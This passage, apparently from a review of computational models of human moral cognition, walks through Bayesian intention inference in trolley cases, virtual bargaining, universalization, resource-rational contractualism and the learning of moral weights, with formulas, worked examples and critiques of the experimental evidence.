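Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also invented a case to show that an intention can include later actions. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but the side track has an empty branch with its own switch. Throwing the first switch sends the boxcar towards the five, which looks terrible unless the agent also means to throw the second switch, in which case nobody dies. A program that evaluated only the first act would classify it as wrong, whereas theirs counts lives at the end of the whole plan. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the act permissible, but they left the experiment for future work.

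### Working out what the agent wants

So far the calculation has assumed that the observer knows the agent's utilities. Usually she sees only what he does and has to reason backwards, which she can do with Bayes' rule. For each combination of desires *D*, a norm *N* and an intention *I*, she multiplies three probabilities: P(*D*, *N*), that an agent has those desires and follows that norm; P(*I* | *D*, *N*), that such an agent would form the intention; and P(*A* | *I*), that the intention would lead to the action *A* she saw. She then divides the product by the overall probability of the action to get the probability of that combination given what he did.

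The program estimates the probability of a given intention by repeated sampling. It generates an agent by drawing desires and a norm at random from the observer's prior beliefs, then computes what that agent would intend to do. It keeps the agent if this matches the observed action and discards it otherwise. After many rounds, the estimated probability is the proportion of the remaining agents who have that intention.

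In the fitted model, the observer gives a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. If he doesn't, there is an independent 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The value he puts on each track also varies randomly, to allow for misperception and whatever else the model leaves out. If this variation follows a standard exponential distribution and we ignore the small penalty for acting, the probabilities are easy to work out by hand.

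| What the agent wants | Prior probability | Throws switch: 5 on main track, 1 on side track | Throws switch: 1 on main track, 5 on side track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 81.2% | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Only the side track dead | 4.3% | always | always |
| Only the main track dead | 4.3% | never | never |
| Both tracks dead | 10.2% | 1/6 | 5/6 |

With five people on the main track and one on the side track, about 74% of the imagined agents throw the switch, and about 6% both throw it and want the person on the side track dead. The chance that an agent who throws it intends to kill is therefore 6/74, or 8%. With one person on the main track and five on the side track, the chance is 49%, six times as high, although the act and the prior beliefs are the same.

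The agents in the second row show why the definition of intention refers to sets of nodes. Such an agent would throw the switch just to save whoever is on the main track, and would also throw it just to kill whoever is on the side track. His plan changes only if both motives are deleted, so he counts as intending both outcomes.

Norms enter in the same way. In some layouts one of the people is the agent's brother, and the model gives a 55% prior chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more. If he does, his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. Suppose he turns the boxcar away from his brother and onto two strangers. Leaving malice aside, 94% of the agents who follow the loved-ones norm would do this and 33% of the rest, which raises the probability that he follows it from 55% to 77%. If he instead sacrifices his brother to save two strangers, the probability falls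 to 10%. (A suspicious observer might conclude that he just wanted to kill his brother, and the full model keeps that possibility open.)

The low prior probabilities of malice serve the same purpose as Mikhail's presumption of innocence, except that evidence can outweigh them. This answers much of Demont's complaint.

### From intentions to permissibility

Two numbers go into the permissibility judgment, the probability *p* that the agent intended harm and the difference Δ between lives saved and lives lost. An S-shaped function turns each into a score between 0 and 1, and the final judgment is a weighted average:

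permissibility = 0.8 × 1 / (1 + exp(−7(1 − *p* − 0.7))) + 0.2 × 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3Δ))

If five people are saved and one is killed, Δ = 4 and the score for lives is 0.77. If *p* is 0.1, the score for intention is 0.80, and permissibility, the weighted average, is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.80. If *p* is 0.6, perhaps because the story includes a grudge, the score for intention falls to 0.11 and permissibility falls to about 0.24, even though the number of survivors is the same.

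Lives carry only a fifth of the weight in the model, but the numbers saved and killed also affect judgments indirectly, and more strongly, because people infer from them what sort of person would act that way. Going from five saved and one killed to one saved and five killed changes the lives part of the formula by only 11 percentage points. But it also raises *p* from about 0.08 to 0.49 in the calculation above, and total permissibility drops from 0.81 to 0.22.

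### The experiment with eleven track layouts

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In every story, a man called Hank threw the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and at least one track held a single person, which makes 11 layouts. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether Hank probably believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

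Participants found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother instead of a stranger. In every layout, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, though his act had both effects. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother.

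The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at *R* = 0.97. It has five adjustable parameters: the three probabilities above, the value of a brother, and the 0.8 weight on intention. A version with only three parameters, which drops the weight and the separate chance of malice towards each track, still reached 0.95. The data therefore barely constrain the split between 0.8 and 0.2, so it does not measure how much people care about intentions.

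A correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 11 averages for permissibility and 39 for all four questions together. Overfitting is also a concern, since someone had to choose four constants in the formula (7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0) as well as the five parameters, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no held-out test. Correlation also ignores errors of level, so a model whose predictions were all exactly 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. An ordinary regression with terms for lives saved, lives lost and the brother might do about as well, though it would need separate coefficients for each question. The Bayesian model's best feature is that it predicts judgments about intentions, norms and permissibility from one set of assumptions about Hank.

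A more serious limitation is that all 11 layouts use the plain side track of Switch, so the victims' deaths are never a means to anything. The layouts differ in how likely Hank seems to be malicious or partial to his brother. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people infer desires from actions and judge accordingly, but it doesn't test double effect.

It also leaves open which judgment comes first. The model derives permissibility from intention, but the philosopher Joshua Knobe has shown that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad, which suggests that moral judgment can influence judgments of intention. Cova, Dupoux and Jacob, in *Moral evaluation shapes linguistic reports of others' psychological states, not theory-of-mind judgments*, reply that disapproval changes only how people report others' states of mind, not what they believe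 about them. If they are right, the model's order could still be correct. But the participants' answers about Hank's intentions were reports, and some may have said that he acted "in order to kill" to condemn him.

### Whether Switch and Loop really differ

For Loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only the direction of the difference, against earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in Loop than in Switch. With its fitted constants, their formula gives Loop a permissibility of 0.16 if intending to hit the man counts as intending harm (*p* = 1), and the same score as Switch if only intending to kill counts. It therefore predicts either no gap between the two cases or one about seven times the nine-point gap found in the 42-country survey.

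Mikhail's rules have the same problem. They treat the collision as a means in both Loop and Footbridge, and so forbid the sacrifice in both cases, but most people accept it in Loop.

Researchers have disputed how large the effect of using someone as a means is, and whether it exists at all. The best comparison is between Loop and a case called Man-in-Front, where the track also loops back but a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley by itself, so his death is only a side effect. May reports that in Mikhail's 2007 data 62% called throwing the switch permissible in Man-in-Front and 48% in Loop. The 16-point gap between the two switch cases in Hauser and colleagues' survey comes from the same comparison.

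Other researchers did not find this effect. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich used a version of Loop with injuries in place of deaths, and their participants tended to accept throwing the switch, with no detectable difference from Switch. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also found that people tended not to think throwing the switch was wrong in Loop. The most damaging result comes from a 2009 experiment led by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who attributes the reaction to Footbridge largely to emotion. He and his colleagues modelled their stories closely on Mikhail's and used fine-grained scales, but found no significant difference between Loop and Man-in-Front.

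Waldmann and Dieterich suspect that the wording influenced readers' judgments. Mikhail's version of Loop calls the man a "heavy object", but his Man-in-Front does not, so readers may have been reacting to the description of a human being as a thing.

A small effect is also easy to miss. If the true rates were 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop, as in the 42 countries, a study asking separate groups a yes-or-no question would need about 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The 42-country survey was far larger, and Loop was below Switch in every country, so the difference of about nine points seems to replicate. This gives some support to a distinction between means and side effects, but Switch and Loop are less closely matched than Loop and Man-in-Front, because they also differ in the layout of the track, which in Loop leads back to the five.

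A nine-point effect doesn't fit a rule that permits one act and forbids the other. May concludes that the evidence for the traditional forms of double effect is weak, and suggests instead that, other things being equal, people think it worse to cause harm as a means than as a side effect. He suspects this is part of a more general tendency to judge agents by how involved they are in bringing about a bad outcome. Physical involvement seems to matter too. People rate dropping the victim onto the track through a trapdoor as somewhat better than pushing him, although both involve the same intention and battery. Neither the grammar nor the Bayesian model has a term for this, so neither can explain why people accept Loop more readily than Footbridge.

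The number of lives saved can also outweigh intended harm more than either model allows. May cites work by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon in which few people objected to sacrificing one person if a billion would otherwise die, especially if the victim would die anyway. Mikhail's principle of double effect doesn't permit an intended battery, however many lives it saves. In the Bayesian formula, an agent who certainly intended harm scores at most 0.21, even for saving the human race.

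Intention has a clearer effect in other stories. In an experiment by Liane Young and colleagues, which May describes, a woman called Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The stories vary whether the powder is sugar or poison and which she believes it is. Participants tended to condemn her when she believed it was poison, even if it was sugar and the friend was fine. They largely excused her when she innocently served poison and the friend died. A model that infers what Grace was trying to do should predict both judgments, unlike a rule that only counts outcomes.

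This account has limits. People tend to think incest is wrong even when it is accidental, so intention apparently matters less for some kinds of wrong than for bodily harm. Mikhail's moral grammar also offers little on fairness. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025) describes its approach as compatible with Mikhail's, but finds that extending his to infants' sense of fairness would take more theory and considerable ingenuity.

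### Animated collisions

Participants who read the trolley stories learn directly what the agent does, what he knows and what will happen. In ordinary life people have to infer much of this from what they see. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) uses short animations instead of stories. A blue figure (the agent) moves around a scene with a green figure (the patient) and a red fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who can't see it. The agent can see it and is immune. In some clips the agent shoves the patient into the fire.

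Earlier researchers had proposed that people judge such scenes directly from visible features. Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin called this "moral kinematics". The features include distance, speed and contact, so an agent who travels further to do harm looks worse. Sosa and colleagues think these features matter only as evidence of what the agent wants.

An early manuscript by Sosa and colleagues gives the reasoning in equations. The agent's utility is *U* = *R* − *C*, where *R* is his reward from the resulting state of the world and *C* is the cost of his action, measured as physical effort. A rational agent acts only if the reward is worth the effort, so someone who exerts six units of effort to get another person burned must value that outcome at six units or more. The model adds up the force the agent applies over time to harm the patient, uses the total to estimate his desire to harm, and makes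 the moral judgment worse in proportion.

Distance and effort usually increase together, but not always. An agent who runs in circles before the shove covers more ground without putting more effort into the harm, and the effort model does not count the extra running. A clip like that could help decide between the two accounts.

The manuscript describes two experiments, one of which repeats Iliev and colleagues' study, and reports that the effort model matches people's judgments in both direction and degree. The published article has three experiments and a fuller theory, in which judgments also depend on the causal role of the agent's action.

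Effort alone would be a poor guide to malice, because it sets only a minimum on how much the agent wants the harm. An agent who finds the patient already standing next to the fireball needs only to nudge him, but may want to harm him as much as an agent who drags him across the screen. The model would treat the nudge as a minor offence. Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplified by leaving out mental effort, delay and fatigue.

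The animations reduce the moral interpretation researchers must supply by hand. Someone must describe the push as a battery in Mikhail's procedure and draw the nodes in Kleiman-Weiner's, whereas a physics simulation can compute the forces and collisions. But researchers still specify which figure is the agent, who can see the fireball and whom it hurts. They also decide which of the agent's movements count as effort towards the harm, which already assumes a view about what the agent was trying to do.

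## Simulated bargains and the question "What if everyone did that?"

Mikhail's definition of battery makes an exception for hypothetical consent, so his rules permit an agent to shove a frail man out of a train's path. Other models use hypothetical consent as the general test of an act, which depends on whether the people it affects would agree to it. The idea comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories on which an act is permissible if everyone relevantly affected could reasonably agree to it. Psychologists who borrow the idea make only the descriptive claim that people sometimes reach their verdicts this way.

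### The blue house

In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) propose a process they call virtual bargaining, in which a person mentally simulates how a conversation between the affected parties would go. They tested it on a case so unusual that nobody would have a ready-made rule for it. A stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his next-door neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached, and the stranger wants an answer today.

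In the first experiment, 151 people chose the most morally acceptable of four options. Refusing the offer respects the neighbour's property, while giving the money to charity probably does the most good. Hank and his neighbour might have agreed to the third option, sharing the money. No theory supports the fourth, in which Hank keeps it all. Sharing was the most popular answer. When the stranger instead wanted Hank's own house painted, very few people thought he should give his neighbour anything.

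In a third version, the neighbour's house was painted by accident and a stranger happened to give Hank $1 million unconditionally. Participants favoured sharing about as often as in the original case, so the preference for sharing isn't by itself evidence of bargaining. The amounts they suggested are more informative. After the accident, nearly everyone suggested a small sum, enough to repaint the house. When Hank had used the house to earn the money, many suggested an even split, which is roughly what two people would agree on if either could block the deal.

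The second experiment asked 24 people to answer in their own words. 74% said Hank should accept, and 61% brought up paying the neighbour before anyone had suggested it. Nobody mentioned charity. Later questions were more leading, and one told participants to imagine Hank phoning the neighbour, yet only 43% thought there was an ethical way for Hank to accept. One of the others wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars." Levine and colleagues suggest that people reserve the word "ethical" for obeying rules. If this explanation is wrong, some participants were saying what would be sensible, and the model partly predicts something other than moral judgment.

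The third experiment put numbers on the bargain. The stranger offered between $100 and $1 million, or threatened the life of Hank's son. The damage ranged from a blue mailbox to the demolition of the house. Each of 360 people saw one offer with all ten kinds of damage, and another 100 said how much they would want in return for letting someone do each of these things to them. The model predicts the proportion of people who find the deal acceptable:

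P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(*u*(offer) − β*u*(compensation))))

Compensation is the 90th percentile of the sums people demanded, enough to satisfy nine in ten. The parameter β allows for trouble and hurt feelings on top of that, and γ controls how steeply acceptance rises. The function *u* converts dollars to utility by raising them to the power 0.25, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

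Suppose the compensation for some damage is $10,000, which has a utility of 10. Levine and colleagues do not report their fitted β and γ, so this example assumes β = 2 and γ = 0.05.

| Offer | Utility of offer | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.2 | 30% |
| $10,000 | 10 | 38% |
| $1 million | 31.6 | 64% |
| Threat to Hank's son (set at $20 million) | 66.9 | 91% |

The real answers had a similar shape. Acceptance levelled off at around 60% however much money the stranger offered, and exceeded 90% for the threat. The fitted model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.935.

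But the formula would also fit people who weren't imagining a bargain. It subtracts a weighted loss from a gain, as would anyone who weighed outcomes and counted the neighbour's loss double. This is clearest in the threat case, where Hank receives no money he could share. The third experiment shows that people take account of what the neighbour would want, but the evidence that they think of the situation as a deal comes mainly from the even splits in the first experiment.

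### The fishing hook

Many moral questions involve a crowd, which is harder to imagine talking to than one neighbour. Plenty of people think it is wrong not to vote, even though a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. When asked why, they tend to say, "What if everyone did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) treat this reply as a method of judgment, which they call universalization.

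The question gives absurd answers if taken literally. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people actually ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so no harm comes from everyone feeling free to become one. The important number is *n*<sub>i</sub>, the number of "interested parties", meaning people who would do the thing if they thought it permissible.

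In the main test case, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook that catches more fish goes on sale. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and has found out that nobody else will. In one version, the others are content with the fish they have. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but don't because they worry about the lake. In both versions, John would do no damage and break no rule by using it.

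Let *U*(*n*) be everyone's total welfare if *n* people use the hook. Universalization compares a world in which nobody feels free to use it with one in which all the interested parties do:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*<sub>i</sub>)) + *a*))

Here τ measures how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and *a* is a general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose each of the twenty people catches 10 fish a week, the hook adds 5, and a collapse leaves everybody with none. Then *U*(0) is 200, *U*(1) is 205 and *U*(20) is 0. The formula compares *U*(0) with *U*(1) if only John is interested, and with *U*(20) if all twenty are. With τ = 0.0068 and *a* = −1.12, it predicts that 76% will accept John's hook in the first version and 44% in the second.

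Those are the percentages Levine and colleagues observed. Two parameters can fit any two percentages, so the fit is not evidence for the formula, but the direction of the difference between the percentages rules out several alternatives.

| Model | What it considers | Only John interested | All twenty interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What John's hook will actually do | acceptable | acceptable |
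| Pessimistic outcome | What one more hook does if all interested parties act anyway | acceptable | acceptable (the fish are already lost) |
| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the hook | acceptable | acceptable |
| Norm | How many people seem to think it wrong | acceptable | less acceptable |
| Universalization | What happens if all interested parties feel free | acceptable | less acceptable |

The norm model is the only other model that predicts the drop, since participants could take the others' restraint as a sign that using the hook is wrong. In a further experiment designed to separate the two models, the others were all interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and none knew of any danger to the lake. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% of participants accepted John's using one, compared with 51% when more than five users would wipe the fish out. The neighbours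 behaved the same way in both stories, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the difference. Some of the gap may reflect doubts about the premise, because 14.6% of a separate group rated even one hook as harmful. Such doubts can't explain the earlier drop from 76% to 44%, because the danger to the lake was the same in both versions of that story.

Levine and colleagues also asked whose welfare counts. They made John a tour-boat operator who wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. His business would survive without the fish, so universal use would not defeat his purpose, which is the test some followers of Kant apply. Still, 71% of participants accepted the oil when nobody else was interested in it and 42% when everybody was, so they seem to consider the welfare of everyone on the lake.

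The most detailed test varied both the number of interested people and the danger point, the number of users at which harm begins. With eight interested people and fish that die out at seven users, the formula above compares 200 with 0 and predicts 44% acceptance. If the harm starts only at ten users, it compares 200 with 240 and predicts 80%. As predicted, observed acceptance fell fastest where the number of interested people passed the danger point, wherever that point was set.

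But most of the 350 participants gave the same answer whatever the number of interested parties, with 55% always accepting John's hook and 18% always rejecting it. Levine and colleagues fitted their formula only to the remaining 27%, whose answers changed with the number. The fit improved (from 621 to 609 on a score where lower is better) when they replaced the idealised *U* with other participants' ratings of how badly things would go. That test compares two versions of universalization among people selected because their answers varied. It supports the formula as an account of a minority, and the majority may have been using outcomes or rules.

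The 350 were also only half of those recruited, because the rest failed questions checking that they had understood and accepted the story. This screening was necessary, since someone who thinks others will copy John is predicting real harm, but it means the 27% figure describes careful readers who were willing to take an artificial premise seriously.

Children show a weaker version of the pattern. Levine and colleagues told 4- to 11-year-olds about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection, and varied whether the other children wanted one too. Of the 180 children who judged both a low-interest and a high-interest story, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 were stricter when everyone was interested, and 11 were stricter when nobody else was. The result is weak evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that people need formal moral theory to reason this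 way.

Adults also endorse the reasoning when they see it written down. In 77% of responses to problems like the fishery, they called "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" a convincing explanation of why the act was wrong. They also found it convincing in 52% of responses about plain harms such as hitting someone, where a single act does harm by itself, so finding a reason convincing seems to be weak evidence that a person used it.

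### When people accept queue-jumping

Universalization can produce a rule where none exists, but people also have to decide when to break existing rules. Queues are a convenient test because almost everyone knows the rule and allows exceptions to it. A customer who got the wrong coffee is usually allowed to go straight back to the counter, but one who is merely in a hurry is not, even though skipping the queue would benefit both equally.

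*Flexibility in Moral Cognition* examines such exceptions with a video game in which characters gather water and sometimes have to queue for it. A separate model, based on game theory, relates judgments of queue-jumping to two considerations. One is whether a group that met repeatedly could sustain a practice of letting people cut in, with nobody gaining by departing from it. The other is the function of a queue, which is to give the reward to those who wait. Serving the customer with the wrong coffee at once fulfils that function because he has already waited, whereas the hurried customer wants the reward without waiting.

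For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2025), Awad, Levine and colleagues collected judgments of queue-jumping in a range of scenarios and built a model of how people's preferences depend on the situation's features. It predicted the judgments better than standard machine-learning methods. The model draws on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. According to Big Think's *Thinking fast and slow about ethics*, the team divides deliberation into thinking about outcomes (for example, that cutting in would help someone a lot) and thinking about agreement (for example, that people accept cutting in for tap water).

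Unlike the trolley cases, these studies show that the same person in a queue can respect a rule, see its purpose and allow an exception within a few seconds. A model that contains only the rule will fail on the exceptions, but one that recalculates everything from scratch does not explain why people bother with the rule. It remains unclear how people decide when to stop following the rule and start thinking.

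### Cheaper and costlier routes to agreement

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interest is for everyone affected to negotiate. Since this is usually impractical, they argue, people use shortcuts that approximate the result of such a negotiation, accepting some loss of accuracy to save time and effort.

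The article uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory, to illustrate what negotiators would agree to. The solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. If the first person gets *k* tokens, the product is *k* × 2(10 − *k*), which is largest at *k* = 5, so they take five each, for a total of $15. The theory differs here from utilitarianism, which would favour the $20 division.

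People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or reusing an earlier agreement instead of actually negotiating. They can also save effort by agreeing on something more general than the case at hand, such as how much each person's welfare should count or which kinds of act to allow.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Friends split a taxi fare | Virtual bargaining | Follow precedent |
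| How much each person counts | An employee asks for more consideration | Ask whether a friend would feel undervalued | Weigh costs and benefits with the usual weights |
| Which acts to allow | Fishermen agree on limits | Universalization | Apply the rule |

Rules and cost-benefit reasoning, which psychologists often treat as rivals, both appear in the right-hand column as cheap substitutes for an agreement.

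The theory predicts that people will switch to a method that takes more effort when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain personally from a new deal. To illustrate the effect of stakes with made-up numbers, suppose that applying a rule takes 1 unit of effort and gives the wrong result 20% of the time, while simulating a negotiation takes 5 units and is wrong 5% of the time. If a mistake is as bad as spending *S* units of effort, the expected loss is 1 + 0.2*S* for the rule and 5 + 0.05*S* for the simulation. The rule is the better choice until *S* reaches about 27.

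Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested the prediction about stakes with 200 people, who gave ratings from 1 to 7. In one story, a doctor faces a line of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. When all the patients had more serious symptoms, the acceptability of starting with the first in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0, and the acceptability of starting with someone else rose from 4.2 to 5.4. In the other story, the stranger wants Hank to paint ten neighbours' front doors. Raising the offer from $50,000 to $5 million lowered the rating for turning him away from 6.4 to 5.9 and raised the rating for accepting from 4.4 to 5.3.

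Wu and colleagues interpret these shifts as a change of method, but the painted-door results could also occur without one. In the 2018 formula, a hundredfold larger offer has about three times the utility, so a person who used virtual bargaining every time would also accept the larger offer more readily. The medical story is better evidence, because the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest stayed the same. But a delay may do disproportionately more harm to a very sick patient, and someone who always weighed outcomes would respond to that. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* combines a similar experiment with a probabilistic model of the choice between simulating and following the rule. Researchers need a model of this kind to distinguish a change of method from a change in what one method recommends.

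Several of the commentaries the journal published in June 2026 dispute how much the theory explains. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the methods may not form the hierarchy the theory describes, because computational capacity alone does not determine which method people use. People also prefer some kinds of judgment to others, and ready-made answers keep influencing them even when they could work out better ones.

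Footbridge illustrates the difficulty. Five lives are at stake and survey participants can take as long as they like, which ought to favour the most careful method, yet about half of them refuse to push. It is also unclear what answer the careful method would give. Neither the person on the bridge nor the person on the side track in Switch would agree to die, so negotiating either case by itself would end in refusal. If all six people had to agree on a policy before learning who would stand where, each would have a five-in-six chance of being saved by the sacrifice and would probably accept it in both cases. Since neither bargain distinguishes Switch from Footbridge, the theory has to attribute the difference in people's judgments to a stored rule, and then explain why they keep applying it when the stakes are so high.

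In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise the theory in response. The original article partly answers Kardos, since it considers social as well as mental effort and lists personal gain as a reason to reopen an agreement. A person might know how to work out a better arrangement but keep to the rule because proposing an exception would start a quarrel. But each kind of effort added to the theory makes it harder to refute. Unless researchers measure effort independently, they can explain any choice of method afterwards by supposing that the alternative required too much of it.

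The target article also concedes that some judgments fall outside its scope, including condemnation of victimless acts and the duty to care for one's own children. It adds that many people object to an exploitative wage even if a desperate worker accepts it, although bargaining theory predicts that deal. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd thinks the concessions should go further. Animals and people not yet born can't bargain, but many people believe they have duties to both. Lloyd also says that rule-based and outcome-based theories can explain more of the evidence than the article acknowledges.

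### Telling a simulation from its results

Levine and colleagues report that virtual bargaining fits the blue-house judgments better than accounts based on rules or welfare (the full study is *When rules are over-ruled*, 2024). In Marr's terms, this is evidence about the top level, meaning which verdict goes with which case. People could reach those verdicts without imagining a conversation. The target article describes an alternative from André and colleagues, who argue that evolution shaped moral intuitions to approximate Nash bargains. People with such intuitions would answer as if they had simulated a negotiation, and so would people who had learned to pay for damage and share windfalls.

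Changing the neighbour's bargaining power could help separate these possibilities. Suppose repainting costs $5,000 and each dollar is equally valuable to both men. If the neighbour can block the deal, the Nash solution maximises (1,000,000 − *x*)(*x* − 5,000), where *x* is the payment to the neighbour, and he gets $502,500. Now suppose the stranger would accept any house in the street and another owner has offered to take $20,000. Hank can get $980,000 without this neighbour, so the first factor becomes 20,000 − *x* and the payment falls to $12,500. Someone who applies a rule about sharing windfalls should still say half. An evolved intuition might also respond to bargaining power, but probably less precisely in such a strange situation.

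Mistakes would be informative too. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point out that real negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it. They expect the same egocentrism to distort imagined negotiations. If so, people who imagine being Hank should expect the neighbour to accept less than people who imagine being the neighbour would demand. This bias also affects judgments of fairness in general, so finding it would not be enough to show that people were imagining a negotiation. A stricter test would be to correct people's beliefs about what this particular neighbour wants and check whether their verdicts change accordingly.

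Someone who understands how people reach agreements should also be able to look at a rule and infer the circumstances that led to it. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller in a village where anyone may take unlimited water from the nearby well, but only one bucket a week from the distant one, unless they are pregnant or sick. The traveller can infer that the distant well is scarce and its water better, perhaps cleaner. Levine and colleagues have not yet tested whether people draw such inferences by reasoning about what the villagers would have agreed to. To test this, they would need rules that are hard to explain in any other way, because a traveller who knew only that people ration scarce things could guess most of this without imagining an agreement.

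## Weighing lives and personal characteristics

A child has a problem much like that traveller's. She sees adults help some people and not others, and has to work out from this how much relatives, friends and strangers count. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model how she could do it. They also use the model to suggest where such weights come from, whereas in the earlier model of Hank at the switch, a brother was worth 30 strangers only because that number fitted the answers.

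### Caring about other people's welfare

The model begins with a selfish agent, whose utility is her own welfare *R*. A less selfish agent *i* also takes other people's utilities into account:

*U*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − γ)*R*<sub>i</sub> + γ Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub>*R*<sub>j</sub>

The sum covers everyone else. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about others in general, and α<sub>ij</sub> sets how much she cares about person *j* in particular. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this utility recursive because one person's utility contains other people's.

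She can't store a separate α for each person, since she also has to make judgments about people she has never met. The model therefore derives α from relationships:

α<sub>ij</sub> = φ<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>p</sub> *w*<sub>p</sub>*f*<sub>p</sub>(*i*, *j*)

*f*<sub>p</sub> is 1 if the two people have relationship *p* and 0 if they don't, and *w*<sub>p</sub> is the weight she gives to that relationship. The relationships are kinship, membership of the same group, a history of returning favours, membership of a wider circle of cooperative people, and simply being a person. The term φ covers feelings the relationships leave out, such as love or hatred. The relationship weights and the weight she puts on herself add up to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on herself.

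Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her group and 0.1 to people in general. Her brother belongs to the last three categories, so his α is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. If she can give up 10 units of welfare to give him 25, her utility changes by 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 1.25, so she favours helping. For a stranger from another group, α is 0.1 and the change is −3.75. Her utility rises only if her brother gains more than 20 units, or the stranger more than 100. If the choice formula from the kidney studies applies with *b* = 1, she helps her brother 78% of the time and the stranger 2% of the time.

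A learner who watches Ana uses Bayes' rule to run this calculation backwards, as the observer of Hank did. The learner also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each person's weights are a random draw from a distribution around the group's average, and the learner estimates the average and the individual weights together. What she learns about one member therefore also affects her estimates for the others.

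Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Using the relationships between agents reduced what a learner had to estimate from 380 values, one for each agent's attitude to each other agent, to a handful of weights per agent. After seeing between 500 and 2,000 choices, most of them by her own relatives and group, the learner had a good estimate of her own group's weights but was still unsure about the other group's. The test used no human data, and the simulated agents chose by the same formula the learner assumed. It therefore shows that the learning problem can be solved, but not that children solve it this way.

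### How values change over generations

The learner also has to settle on weights of her own, and the model puts two pressures on her. One is to match the people she cares about, starting with whoever brings her up. This passes values on and blends them, but it can't produce a value that nobody in the society holds yet. The other pressure is towards consistency. She looks for weights that minimise

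Σ<sub>j</sub> (α<sub>ij</sub> − Σ<sub>p</sub> *w*<sub>p</sub>*f*<sub>p</sub>(*i*, *j*))<sup>2</sup>

where α<sub>ij</sub> is how much she actually values each person, feelings included. If Ana falls in love with the stranger, his α might rise to 0.5 while her principles still give him 0.1. The only relationship the two share is being people, so to close the gap she has to put more weight on people in general, which benefits every other stranger too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with the runaway slave Jim conflicts with the values he grew up with.

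In the simulations, the first generation cared mainly about their kin and group. When 25% of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial weights predominated after three generations. At 15% the shift took many generations, and at 5% there was very little. When agents instead formed attachments mostly to people they already dealt with, the shift took around ten generations even at 25%. Without the pressure towards consistency, hardly anything changed, whatever the rate of attachment. The model thus predicts that a society's concern widens faster when people become attached to outsiders more often. An admired moral figure can also shift values within a generation, but the shift continues to grow only if later generations keep retelling the figure's story.

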